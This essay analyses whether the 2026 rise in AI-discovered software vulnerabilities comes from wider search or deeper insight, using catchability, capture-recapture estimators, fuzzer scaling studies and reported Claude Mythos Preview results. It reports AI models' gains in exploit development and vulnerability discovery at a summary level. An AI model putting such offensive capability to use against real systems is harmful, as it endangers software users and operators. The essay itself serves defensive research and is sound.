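# Telling Broad Search from Deep Insight in AI Vulnerability Discovery

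## Two explanations for a surge in AI-found vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading data they should not see or by taking over the machine. Attackers look for these flaws to break in, and defenders look for them to repair the code first. For decades, people did this with fairly simple automated tools. Since 2024 they have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and in 2026 the number of reported vulnerabilities rose steeply. The main public catalogue gives each entry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 new entries from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the entries in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder, but most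 entries list no tool at all, so the true share is probably higher.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning spotting vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Later that month Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. But Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen.

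These two verdicts on the model can be compatible, because a new searcher can find hundreds of overlooked flaws in two different ways. Broad search means examining more code, more often, and so finding many flaws that existing searchers could have found with enough effort. Deep insight means finding flaws that existing searchers would practically never find, however hard they tried. Somebody with an older model and a large budget could reproduce most of the surge if broad search explains most of it, but not if deep insight does.

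### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A typical vulnerability is a mundane coding mistake. For example, a program sets aside 100 bytes of memory for a name and copies in the input without checking its length, so a longer name overwrites neighbouring memory. A flaw is called a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them, but most claims about AI discovery use the wider sense. Once a flaw is public, it usually gets a CVE number. CVE numbers are convenient to count, but they are a poor measure of how many flaws were found. Mozilla's engineers explain in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that they filed 316 internally discovered bugs in one Firefox release under three CVE numbers.

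The standard tool for automated search is the fuzzer, which feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzers are fast and need no understanding of the code, but they do badly when the input that triggers a flaw is hard to generate, or when the flaw causes no visible failure (for example, when a login page admits the wrong person without crashing). According to Mozilla, the best human researchers find what fuzzers miss largely by reasoning through the source code, which is slow and depends on scarce expertise.

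Language models also reason through source code, usually within a harness, the software that chooses which code the model reads, gives it tools and checks its findings. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple harness in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms guesses and runs the program to test them. Many copies work in parallel, each starting from a different file, with the most promising files first. A final copy then judges whether each report is real and worth attention.

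That checking matters because of false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that are not real. A false report takes almost no effort to produce but a lot to refute. Mozilla had tried using earlier models, such as GPT-4, to read high-risk code, but they produced too many false positives to be practical at scale. This changed when harnesses let the model build and run a test case for each suspected vulnerability. So part of what looks like improvement in the models is improvement in the harnesses, and Mozilla credits both.

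Finding a flaw is also a different skill from writing an exploit, a working method of using it. Carlini and colleagues took vulnerabilities that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The flaws were the same both times, so the jump lies entirely in exploitation. (The exploits also ran against a test setup without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised web page. A real attacker would have needed further flaws to get past it.)

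The research group Epoch AI made the same distinction in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence up to June 2026. It found a clear advance in exploit development, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on its combined index of benchmarks. For discovery, it found no benchmark still hard enough to separate the best models, and it could not rule out that the surge came from a sharp rise in spending. Anthropic's "leap" covers both skills, but the evidence is firmer for exploit development, while Mozilla's remark was about discovery.

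### Catchability

Catchability makes the difference between the two explanations more precise. The catchability of bug $i$, written $p_i$, is the probability that a given searcher finds it per unit of effort, such as a day of an expert's time, one run of a model or one input from a fuzzer. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) develops a version of this for fuzzers by borrowing from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited sample. Each generated input corresponds to a captured animal, and each kind of program behaviour, such as a particular memory error, corresponds to a species. A rare species is one that very few inputs belong to.

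If the units of effort are independent, a searcher who spends $n$ units on the code that contains the bug finds it with probability

$$1-(1-p_i)^n.$$

A bug with a catchability of one in a thousand has about a 10% chance of being found with a hundred units of effort, and a 95% chance with three thousand. Broad search raises the amount of effort, $n$, while deep insight raises the bug's catchability, $p_i$, from practically zero to a useful level.

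When $p_i$ is small, a bug's chance of discovery depends almost entirely on the product of its catchability and the effort spent. A bug with a catchability of one in a million has the same chance of discovery after 100,000 units of effort, about 10%, as a bug with a catchability of one in a thousand has after 100. Someone who sees only the list of finds therefore cannot tell which factor grew.

"Practically never" therefore also depends partly on budgets. Suppose an expert has a one-in-a-million chance per day of noticing some flaw. A hundred experts working 250 days a year for forty years would put in a million days and have a 63% chance of finding it. Nobody is going to pay for that, so the flaw is out of reach in practice, although a human could find it.

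Böhme distinguishes a fuzzer's effectiveness, the number of species in its search space, from its efficiency, the number it discovers per input. A fuzzer's search space can have a hard boundary. If the fuzzer never generates a certain kind of file, it will never trigger a bug that needs one. Human reviewers have no such known boundary, which is much of why people argue about what reviewers could have found.

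The formula overestimates the chance that repeated searching will find a bug, because it assumes that attempts are independent. A person who rereads a file tends to repeat the same oversight, and copies of one model can share a blind spot. Effort also has to include failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs over the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but they note that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

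Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled much the same split well before the surge. In their model the rate of discovery falls over time as

$$R = Ct^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is roughly the starting rate and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the search dries up. From earlier studies they took an $\alpha$ of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers, which soon stop finding anything new, and about 0.4 for the crowd of people who report bugs to companies for payment. They then imagined two AI systems. One has the human $\alpha$ but works ten times faster. The other starts at the human rate with an $\alpha$ ten times smaller, so it keeps finding the hard flaws after the easy ones have gone.

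The faster system leads at first, but the more creative one eventually overtakes it. If "ten times faster" means ten attempts where people make one, then by the equation the creative system moves ahead in weekly finds at about week 46 and in total finds after roughly three years. The inputs are rough, and Lohn and Jackson say their own numbers are too. Still, if the pattern roughly holds, speed would produce many finds in the first few months, so a large early count is weak evidence of depth.

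### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that AI finds vulnerabilities humans missed may mean any of three things.

The speed claim is that AI finds the same flaws as other searchers, only sooner. On this view, those searchers were already working on the code containing the flaws and had a fair chance of finding them.

The neglect claim is that AI finds flaws that people could have found but nobody had looked for. In this case, $p_i$ was reasonably high all along and $n$ was close to zero. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* in March 2026 that "a scarcity of elite attention" had protected a great deal of software. Experts studied browsers because they were valuable, high-status targets, and left routers, printers and hospital systems alone. Ptacek grants that deep insight sometimes matters in this work, but recalls that over his 15 years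 as a professional, the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones.

The reach claim is that AI finds flaws people would not have found with any realistic amount of effort. It is the only one of the three claims that is about deep insight. The other two are about broad search, even when the flaws are severe and extremely numerous.

Anthropic's own technical report contains both explanations. Carlini and colleagues write that the survival of an old flaw in the video library FFmpeg "points to the qualitative difference that advanced language models provide". They say the lesson of an old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD is "sheer scalability", meaning that models can check every important file, including the ones people skip because they assume someone has already looked. The FFmpeg remark leans towards reach, and the FreeBSD remark matches the neglect claim almost word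 for word. The two remarks are consistent because different bugs can have different explanations, and a single campaign will probably contain a mixture.

A count of findings cannot settle the reach claim, because the claim concerns what people would have found with effort that they never spent. Ten thousand new vulnerabilities could all be flaws that people would have found if they had looked harder. Knowing that the flaws had gone unnoticed does not help much, since that is true of every newly found flaw. Böhme stresses that a fuzzer's failure to expose a vulnerability does not mean that none exists. By the same logic, people's failure to find a flaw does not mean that they could not have found it.

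The figures on who gets credit have the same problem. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the finder credits in CVE records from January to October 2026 went to people or groups who had never received one before. The search must have widened to some extent, but a newcomer with a very capable model would also appear in the records as a first-time finder.

Mozilla's verdict is also a counterfactual judgement and deserves the same scrutiny. Its engineers have years of experience with the work of top researchers, so their opinion is some evidence. They also argue that Firefox's designers made it modular so that people could reason about whether it is correct. But following a bug report is much easier than picking the right file out of thousands with no assurance that it contains a bug. "Could have been found" requires only that $p_i$ is above zero, so a probability of one in a million would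 satisfy it as well as one in a hundred.

### Which humans

Any comparison with "humans" needs a stated baseline, and stating the baselines resolves a good part of the April disagreement. Anthropic claimed that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans", while Mozilla claimed that the most skilled humans could have found these bugs. Both claims can be true, because the model may well show deep insight compared with an average reviewer but may show none compared with an elite specialist. A team of specialists with fuzzers and several months to work is a harder standard still.

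Published evaluations rarely help decide between the two explanations. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, only about 12% of assessments compare an AI system with people. Some of these comparisons use professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, and others use players in hacking competitions.

Even the word "expert" can mislead, because a system could earn that rating by reporting only shallow bugs. Lbath and colleagues rate a system as expert when its reports prove correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. They chose this measure, sensibly, because anyone can check the reports a system delivers, whereas nobody knows which flaws it missed. Their top grade is closer to a measure of depth, since it requires the same accuracy on code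 that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. But it doesn't show how hard anyone had looked at the particular lines where the flaw was.

The right baseline for telling broad search from deep insight is the strongest one, because deep insight by definition means finding flaws that existing searchers would miss on any budget. The set of existing searchers changes over time, and by 2026 it included earlier AI models, so last year's model, given a larger budget, may still find a flaw that no human team could.

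Nobody can rerun the past twenty years with more reviewers, so the evidence is indirect. When two searches cover the same code, the overlap between their finds can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Rediscovery rates, which measure how often a second party independently finds the same flaw, should be high if AI is only finding flaws sooner than people would, and close to zero if people could not find them. A bug may be old because it was hard to find, or only because nobody looked. Records of large AI campaigns show what the searchers found and sometimes what they spent, and comparisons on shared code show how far AI systems, fuzzers and human reporters find the same flaws. Experimenters can also test whether a weaker or cheaper searcher can find a celebrated bug. When people offer a single finding as proof of insight, one has to ask what a person would have needed to notice to find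 the flaw, and whether anyone had tried.

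## Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain from the overlap between searches

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a large program contains, so we can't directly measure what share of them a searcher has found. Benchmarks usually avoid this problem by scoring an AI system on a list of known vulnerabilities. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Test* that this score is biased, because a system gets no credit for finding a real flaw that isn't on the list.

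Biologists have the same problem counting animals. One method they use is capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a population from how many members two or more samples share. There are probably few bugs to find if two searchers keep finding the same ones, but there may be many if their lists hardly overlap.

The number of bugs left in a program helps distinguish broad search from deep insight. If thousands of bugs of ordinary catchability remain, any energetic newcomer will find hundreds that nobody has reported. If earlier searchers have already found nearly all the bugs, hundreds of new finds are much more surprising. However, estimates of how many remain can be too high or too low by a large factor because bugs differ in catchability, and those differences are themselves in dispute.

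### Counting frogs in a pond

In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed applying the method to software and explained it with an example about frogs. Suppose you catch 41 frogs, band each one and release them. A week later, you catch 62 frogs and find that six have bands.

If the second catch is a fair sample of the pond, the share of banded frogs in it should match the share in the whole pond. Write $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the two catches, $m$ for the number of frogs in both and $N$ for the unknown total. Then $m/n_2 = n_1/N$, and so

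$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{41 \times 62}{6} \approx 424.$$

This is the Lincoln index. For software, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of bugs that each of two searchers finds, and $m$ is the number that both find.

The index is shaky when the overlap is small. One banded frog fewer would have raised the estimate to 508, and with no banded frogs at all the formula divides by zero. Geer therefore recommends a corrected version, which statisticians call the Chapman estimator:

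$$N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{42 \times 63}{7} - 1 = 377.$$

Both versions need the same assumptions. The population of bugs must stay the same between the two samples, with none added or fixed. Whoever compares the lists must remove false positives and recognise when two reports describe the same bug. The searches must be independent, so that a bug found by one is neither more nor less likely to be found by the other. Every bug should also be equally easy to find.

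Ordinary bug hunting violates nearly all of these assumptions. Maintainers repair a reported flaw, so nobody can find it a second time. Publishing a flaw also leads other researchers to look at similar code. Matching the reports takes work too, because two people may notice the same mistake in different places and describe it differently.

### Estimating from shrinking catches

Geer's other method suits software better in one respect, because it expects each find to leave the pond. Hunt for a fixed time, catch $n_1$ frogs and keep them. Then hunt for the same time again and catch $n_2$. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, $n_1/N_0 = n_2/(N_0 - n_1)$, where $N_0$ is the number at the start. This gives the removal estimate:

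$$N_0 = \frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}.$$

Catches of 78 and 57 give an estimate of about 290 frogs. The method requires that the population change only through the removals, that the two hunts be equal in effort and skill, and that the pond be small enough for the drop in the catch to be visible. The estimate is also very sensitive to the size of the catches. If the second hunt had caught 64 frogs instead of 57, the estimate would have been 435.

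Geer suggested treating the stream of patches for a large body of code as a removal process. A steady flow of patches over the years might then mean that the pool of vulnerabilities is too large for the removals to shrink it noticeably. But the flow also depends on how hard people are looking. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of new CVE entries more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. With their two counts, the removal formula gives an impossible population of about minus 31,000, because search effort was not equal in the two years.

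A language model can break the assumption of a constant fraction in another way. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities. With nine in a file, the models typically reported only three or four, as if they stopped after a few. They were older models such as Llama 3.3, but any searcher that does this would distort the removal estimate. Suppose it reports three of the nine bugs, somebody repairs them, and it then reports three more. Because the two catches are equal, the formula gives an infinite pool, although only three bugs are left.

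The two methods are also related, so agreement between them is only a weak check. If no bugs had been repaired, a second searcher exactly as good as the first would find $n_1$ bugs, and $m$ of those would be repeats. If the repeats are repaired first, the second searcher finds only $n_2 = n_1 - m$ bugs. Then $n_1 - n_2 = m$, and the removal estimate equals the Lincoln index.

### More than two searches

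With several searches, one can also use how often each bug turned up. Let $t$ be the number of searches, $S$ the number of distinct bugs found, $f_1$ the number that exactly one search found and $f_2$ the number that exactly two found. The statistician Anne Chao's lower bound for the total is

$$S + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The idea is that bugs found only once or twice are the best guide to the bugs found zero times. If many bugs turned up once and few turned up twice, a lot of others probably slipped through. More exactly, if every search has the same chance $p$ of finding a given bug, but $p$ differs from bug to bug, the expected number that all $t$ searches miss is $E f_0 = \sum (1-p)^t$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality links it to the expected numbers found once and twice:

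$$\left(\frac{E f_1}{t}\right)^2 \le E f_0 \cdot \frac{2\,E f_2}{t(t-1)}.$$

Rearranging this gives the second term of the bound. Chao's formula doesn't assume that all bugs are equally easy to find, but it gives only a minimum. It still requires independent searches, a fixed population and correct matching, and every searcher must have the same chance of finding a given bug. When two searches find the same number of bugs, the formula reduces to the Lincoln index.

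Software engineers used these methods on ordinary defects long before anyone used them on AI. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), the first was Mills in 1972. He planted artificial defects in a system before testing it, then used the share of them that testers found to estimate the share of real defects found. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, so the method overstates how thorough the testers were and underestimates the number of defects remaining.

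Later work let several inspectors read the same document separately and sorted the possible assumptions into four models. In M0, all defects are equally easy and all inspectors equally able. Mh lets the defects differ, Mt lets the inspectors differ, and Mth allows both. (Geer's column, citing a review of the field, attaches Mh to inspectors who differ and Mt to defects that differ. This appears to be a slip. In the biologists' usage, h stands for heterogeneity among the animals and t for time, because some days are better for trapping than others. The inspectors take the place of the days.)

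Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, studied what happens when the assumptions fail. They used simulated design reviews because nobody can set the true difficulty of a defect in a real one. In their simulations, the estimator for Mt did better than the one for Mh, and it improved further when they grouped defects by difficulty and estimated each group separately. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues later reviewed the research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, which Geer cites. They report that most evaluations recommend Mh with the jackknife estimator, which uses the number of inspectors who found each defect.

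Briand and colleagues, for example, did so with NASA professionals' inspections of requirements documents that had between 15 and 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no model was accurate enough. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also got underestimates when people searched for spelling and grammar mistakes. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) warned that even a good estimator is occasionally far off, so a user cannot tell whether to trust it in a given case.

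A comparison of one AI system with one human team has two searchers, fewer than the minimum in these trials. The AI system and the human team are also likely to be good at different things, and none of the four models allows for that. Mth multiplies one number for the inspector's ability by one number for the defect's difficulty, so a better inspector is always more likely to find any given defect.

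### How the estimate fails in each direction

Two invented examples show how large the errors can be. Each has 1,000 real bugs and two searchers working independently. Each probability is the chance that one searcher finds a given bug over a whole search.

In the first example, 100 bugs are easy and 900 are hard. Each searcher finds any given easy bug with probability 0.5 and any given hard bug with probability 0.01. On average, then, each finds 50 easy bugs and 9 hard ones, or 59 in all. They share 25 easy bugs and almost never a hard one. The Lincoln index gives

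$$\frac{59 \times 59}{25} \approx 139.$$

Together the searchers have found about 93 different bugs. From the overlap, they would estimate a total of 139 and conclude that they had found two thirds of the bugs, when more than nine tenths remain undiscovered. Chao's bound also gives 139, which is correct as a minimum but not very useful.

Grouping the bugs by difficulty helps only partly. For the easy bugs, each searcher finds 50 and they share 25, so the estimate is exactly 100. For the hard bugs, each finds 9 and they usually share none, so the Chapman correction gives an estimate of 99 when there are actually 900. Vander Wiel and Votta's advice applies only if more than one reviewer finds some of the faults in each group, and hard bugs are the most likely to fail that condition.

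A third searcher of exactly the same kind, with ten times the budget, would find nearly all the easy bugs and about 86 of the hard ones, or about 186 in total. That is more than the estimated number of bugs in the whole program, even though this searcher has no special insight and has only put in more effort.

In the second example, the searchers are specialists. One might be good at memory errors and the other at mistakes in login logic. Each finds the 500 bugs in its own half with probability 0.4 and the other 500 with probability 0.02. Each therefore finds 200 bugs in its own half and 10 in the other, for a total of 210. They share 4 bugs in each half, or 8 altogether, and the index gives

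$$\frac{210 \times 210}{8} \approx 5{,}500.$$

This time the estimate is more than five times too high. Chao's formula gives the same number, so its result is no longer a lower bound when the searchers are specialists.

A single formula explains both errors. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the two searchers' average chances of finding a bug, and let $\overline{p_1p_2}$ be the average chance that both find it. The searchers find about $N\bar p_1$ and $N\bar p_2$ bugs and share about $N\,\overline{p_1p_2}$, so the index comes out near

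$$N \times \frac{\bar p_1\,\bar p_2}{\overline{p_1p_2}}.$$

The overlap estimate is accurate when how hard a bug is for one searcher to find is unrelated to how hard it is for the other. The estimate is too low when the same bugs are easy for both, and too high when bugs that are easy for one are hard for the other. A small overlap can therefore mean that there are many bugs or that the searchers have different abilities, and a large overlap can mean that there are few bugs or that both searchers miss the same ones.

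### Repeating the same search

As a control, researchers can run each searcher twice from scratch and compare the overlap between its two runs with the overlap between different searchers. This helps to distinguish a large pool of bugs from differences in ability. If the pool is large and every bug is equally hard to catch, a searcher will repeat its own finds as rarely as other searchers' finds, whereas a specialist will repeat its own far more often. The table applies this comparison to the two examples and to a program that actually contains 5,500 equally catchable bugs.

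| Program | Bugs found per run | Shared by two different searchers | Shared by two runs of one searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bugs, easy and hard | 59 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 bugs, two specialists | 210 | 8 | 80 |
| 5,500 equally catchable bugs | 210 | 8 | 8 |

The repeated runs are needed to tell the specialists' program from the one with 5,500 bugs. But they don't help with the program that has easy and hard bugs, where both searchers miss the same 900 bugs for the same reason.

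It is convenient to turn the comparison into a ratio. If $m_{AB}$ is the overlap between searchers A and B, and $m_{AA}$ and $m_{BB}$ are the overlaps between repeated runs of each, the ratio

$$\frac{m_{AB}}{\sqrt{m_{AA}\,m_{BB}}}$$

is 1, on average, when the same bugs are easy for both searchers in the same proportions, and it falls towards 0 as their strengths diverge. For the specialists it is 0.1. It also copes fairly well with unequal budgets. In the program with easy and hard bugs, comparing an ordinary searcher with the one that has ten times the budget gives a ratio of about 0.98. So extra effort of the same kind barely lowers it.

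A low ratio shows that the searchers find different bugs, but it cannot by itself show deep insight. Two identical teams would get a low ratio if one read the network code and the other read the image code, so both searchers should get the same files. Even then, a low ratio could mean that each has its own specialty, or that one finds everything the other does and more. Someone has to check which bugs each searcher missed to tell which explanation is right.

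This control works well for AI systems because a fresh run has no memory of the last one. People remember their earlier searches, so the closest substitute for them is to compare two people or teams with similar training and experience.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, searched the same code repeatedly, as an overlap estimate requires, though they had a different aim. Their employer, Snyk, sells a static analyser, which checks source code against rules without running it. They gave ten small JavaScript applications to five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each configuration five times with the same prompt. They also ran the analyser five times and used its 44 findings as a reference list.

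Perfect overlap between repeated runs means that a searcher has found all it can, and other searchers may still find more. The analyser gave the same 44 findings in all five runs, which would imply that there was nothing else to find if the runs were treated as independent samples. But in one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection (a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query) that was not on the list, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real.

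The models were much less consistent. Counting each configuration separately, they matched 158 of the analyser's findings, and 134 of those matches appeared in all five runs. They also made 161 distinct reports that matched nothing on the list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run, 24 in two and 22 in all five. Put into Chao's formula, the unmatched reports give

$$161 + \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{80^2}{2 \times 24} \approx 268,$$

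which would mean at least 107 more flaws that no run had reported.

That number is unreliable as it stands, because nobody had checked which of the reports were real. The formula squares $f_1$, so false positives that appear once inflate the estimate sharply. If half of the 80 one-off reports were false, the estimate of unseen flaws would drop from 107 to 27. The matching rule probably inflates $f_1$ as well. Two reports counted as the same only if they matched in flaw type, file and line, so a run that reported the same flaw on a neighbouring line added a new one-off.

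Keeping only the reports that recur does not remove every false one. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints the query and returns an empty list. Somebody therefore has to confirm the reports before their overlap can be used to estimate how many real bugs remain.

### Undiscovered species

For an automated searcher, a more modest question is often easier to answer. Instead of asking how many bugs exist, one can ask how likely the next attempt is to find something new. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is

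$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $f_1$ is the number of things seen exactly once.

Of the $n$ attempts in the sample, $f_1$ found something that no other attempt did, so each of those finds would have been new if that attempt had come last. If the attempts are independent draws from the same source, the next one should find something new with a probability of about $f_1/n$.

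Böhme, who treats program behaviours as species, used this to judge when a fuzzer has run long enough. A fuzzer called AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. Each species was a path through the code, together with whether the input crashed the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had seen 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

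AFL never crashed the program. On its own, a week without crashes is little evidence of how safe the program is. But the estimated chance of discovering a new path is an upper bound on the chance that the next input triggers a new crash, because any such input would also count as discovering a new path.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, using Chao's formula with the number of inputs in place of $t$. The estimate was first too high and then too low. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths and the formula implied a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, it implied only about 5,200, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

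AFL probably caused part of this. It keeps inputs that reach new code and builds later inputs from them, so its attempts are not independent draws from a fixed source. Böhme attributes an inaccurate forecast early in the run to the same behavior. Ten minutes in, the method predicted that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but it had executed 83.3%.

All these estimates apply only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files. A different searcher can reach a different set of species. Shi and colleagues gave five AI configurations the inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours, by which time its progress had largely levelled off. With 12 more hours on each of 11 programs, the AI systems found 13 distinct bugs, all in six of the programs. This does not prove that fuzzing could never have found them. Part of the gap comes from what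 counted as a bug, because the AI systems also looked for hangs, memory leaks and wrong behaviour, many of which a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would miss however long it ran.

### What happens when a searcher only works harder

Fuzzing also gives a good picture of how pure search scales, because adding machines doesn't change how a fuzzer searches. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this with almost 300 open-source programs, two popular fuzzers and more than four years of processor time. They simulated the extra machines by compressing the time of real runs. Their results are optimistic because they assumed that twice as many machines would produce twice as many inputs and share their progress perfectly.

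On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines needed less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so a steady supply of new bugs required exponentially more machines. In the paper's example, a company uses a hundred times more machines and finds five new bugs. Once those are fixed, an attacker needs at least a hundred times more machines than the company used to find another five.

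This follows from the formula for catchability. A bug with catchability $p$ is very unlikely to turn up until the number of attempts nears $1/p$, and almost certain to soon after. So $n$ attempts find roughly the bugs with $p$ above $1/n$, and doubling $n$ adds those between $1/n$ and $1/(2n)$. Böhme and Falk simulated programs in which catchability was spread evenly over 32 successive halvings. With 1,000 bugs, each doubling of the number of attempts finds about 31 more.

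The total therefore grows with the logarithm of the effort, and the rate of new finds falls as one over the effort. This corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1 in Lohn and Jackson's equation for declining discovery rates. The pattern depends on the bugs' difficulty being spread out like this. If all of them were equally hard, most would turn up at about the same time. Real programs can also depart from the pattern. When Böhme and Falk continued fuzzing the library libxml2 for three months, AFL reached new parts of the code and the growth became steeper.

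If AI systems scale in a similar way, each doubling of the budget on the same code should add roughly the same number of new bugs. A new model that finds several times as many bugs on the same budget has probably made many of them easier to catch. Security researchers made a related point when Böhme and Falk asked for reactions. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, replied that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that a better way of generating inputs can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude.

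But the law applies to one searcher on one body of code. A searcher who moves to a program nobody has examined starts again at the beginning of the curve, where bugs take little effort to find. Another commenter concluded that fuzzing everything a little must be a lucrative way to find easy bugs. A campaign across a thousand neglected projects could therefore find many vulnerabilities without any rise in catchability.

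### Whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Repairing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but achieves almost nothing if it has six thousand, unless an attacker happened to know the same one. Geer presented the frog methods as a way to answer Schneier's question.

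Spring (2023) argued from theory, in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. The argument rests partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. No tool can therefore guarantee a complete list of flaws for every program. This doesn't imply that every program has endless flaws, and some small programs have been proved to meet their specifications.

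Spring's more practical point is that a vulnerability is a breach of a security policy, and policies differ. A server that answers address lookups from anyone on the internet is working properly if its owner intends it as a public service, but has a flaw if it is meant only for one company's staff. To that extent, the number of vulnerabilities in a piece of software isn't fixed, as capture-recapture assumes it is.

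The surge of 2026 revived the question. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, apply the removal estimate to argue that AI has shown vulnerabilities to be dense. They work for HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which firms pay outsiders for reporting bugs. Suppose, they write, that one team of human testers finds 80 vulnerabilities and a second team then finds 60 more. The estimate is 320. Then suppose an AI system finds 800 on its first pass and 720 on its second:

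$$N_0 = \frac{800^2}{800 - 720} = 8{,}000.$$

They conclude that the pond was always deep and that earlier searchers had only skimmed the surface.

Aggarwal and Singh invented all four catches. They introduce the AI figures with the word "hypothetically", and their conclusion that the pool is huge comes entirely from choosing 720 for the second pass. A second pass of 400 would have given an estimate of 1,600. The real results they cite can't replace the invented figures. One is a two-week scan of Firefox in which Claude Opus 4.6 filed 112 reports and Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, but this is a single catch and the method needs two. They also treat the jump in working exploits from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a difference in "capture capability", but the jump was in exploiting flaws, which has no bearing on how many are left to find.

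The example's numbers are also hard to reconcile. If the program contained 8,000 equally catchable bugs, a team that found 80 would have removed 1% of them, and the next team should have found about 79. A fall to 60 makes sense only if the human teams had practically no chance of finding most of the 8,000. Aggarwal and Singh more or less say so when they blame the drop on the "limited reach" of earlier methods. In that case, the AI system has changed the catchability of the bugs as well as the estimate, and the number of bugs within reach can differ greatly between searchers of the same program.

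It would also be unclear whether the reach had grown through broader search or deeper insight. Suppose the human teams had time to read only one twenty-fifth of the code, and bugs are spread evenly through it. There would be 320 bugs in the part they read and 8,000 in the whole program. An AI system that read everything could then produce all of the invented figures by finding only bugs that the human teams would have caught if they had read the same code. So broad search could explain even real catches of 800 and 720.

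In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin describes the change differently, as a shift from sparse to dense sampling. Attackers and defenders each used to examine a small part of an enormous amount of code, so they rarely found the same bugs. AI lets them sample the code densely. Chauvin also notes that the overlap depends on who is searching. Attackers deliberately look at code that nobody fuzzes, to avoid bugs that defenders will find anyway, but an attacker and a defender who use the same AI model would probably find many of the same bugs.

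Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Chauvin reasons that most of that code had never been seriously reviewed, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone who happens to read the right lines. This is an expert's guess, not based on overlap data, and it is far above the 10% that the first pass catches in HackerOne's example.

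Running the same model on the same code again, with the same effort and after the first set of flaws is repaired, would distinguish the two views. If the first pass found 800 severe flaws, the second should find 720 based on HackerOne's figures, or about 200 if the catch rate is 75%. Finding 200 would mean that the model was running out of bugs it could catch easily. Many harder bugs could still remain, as in the first example, where the two searchers seemed nearly finished even though 900 hard bugs were still in the code.

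## How often people independently find the same vulnerability

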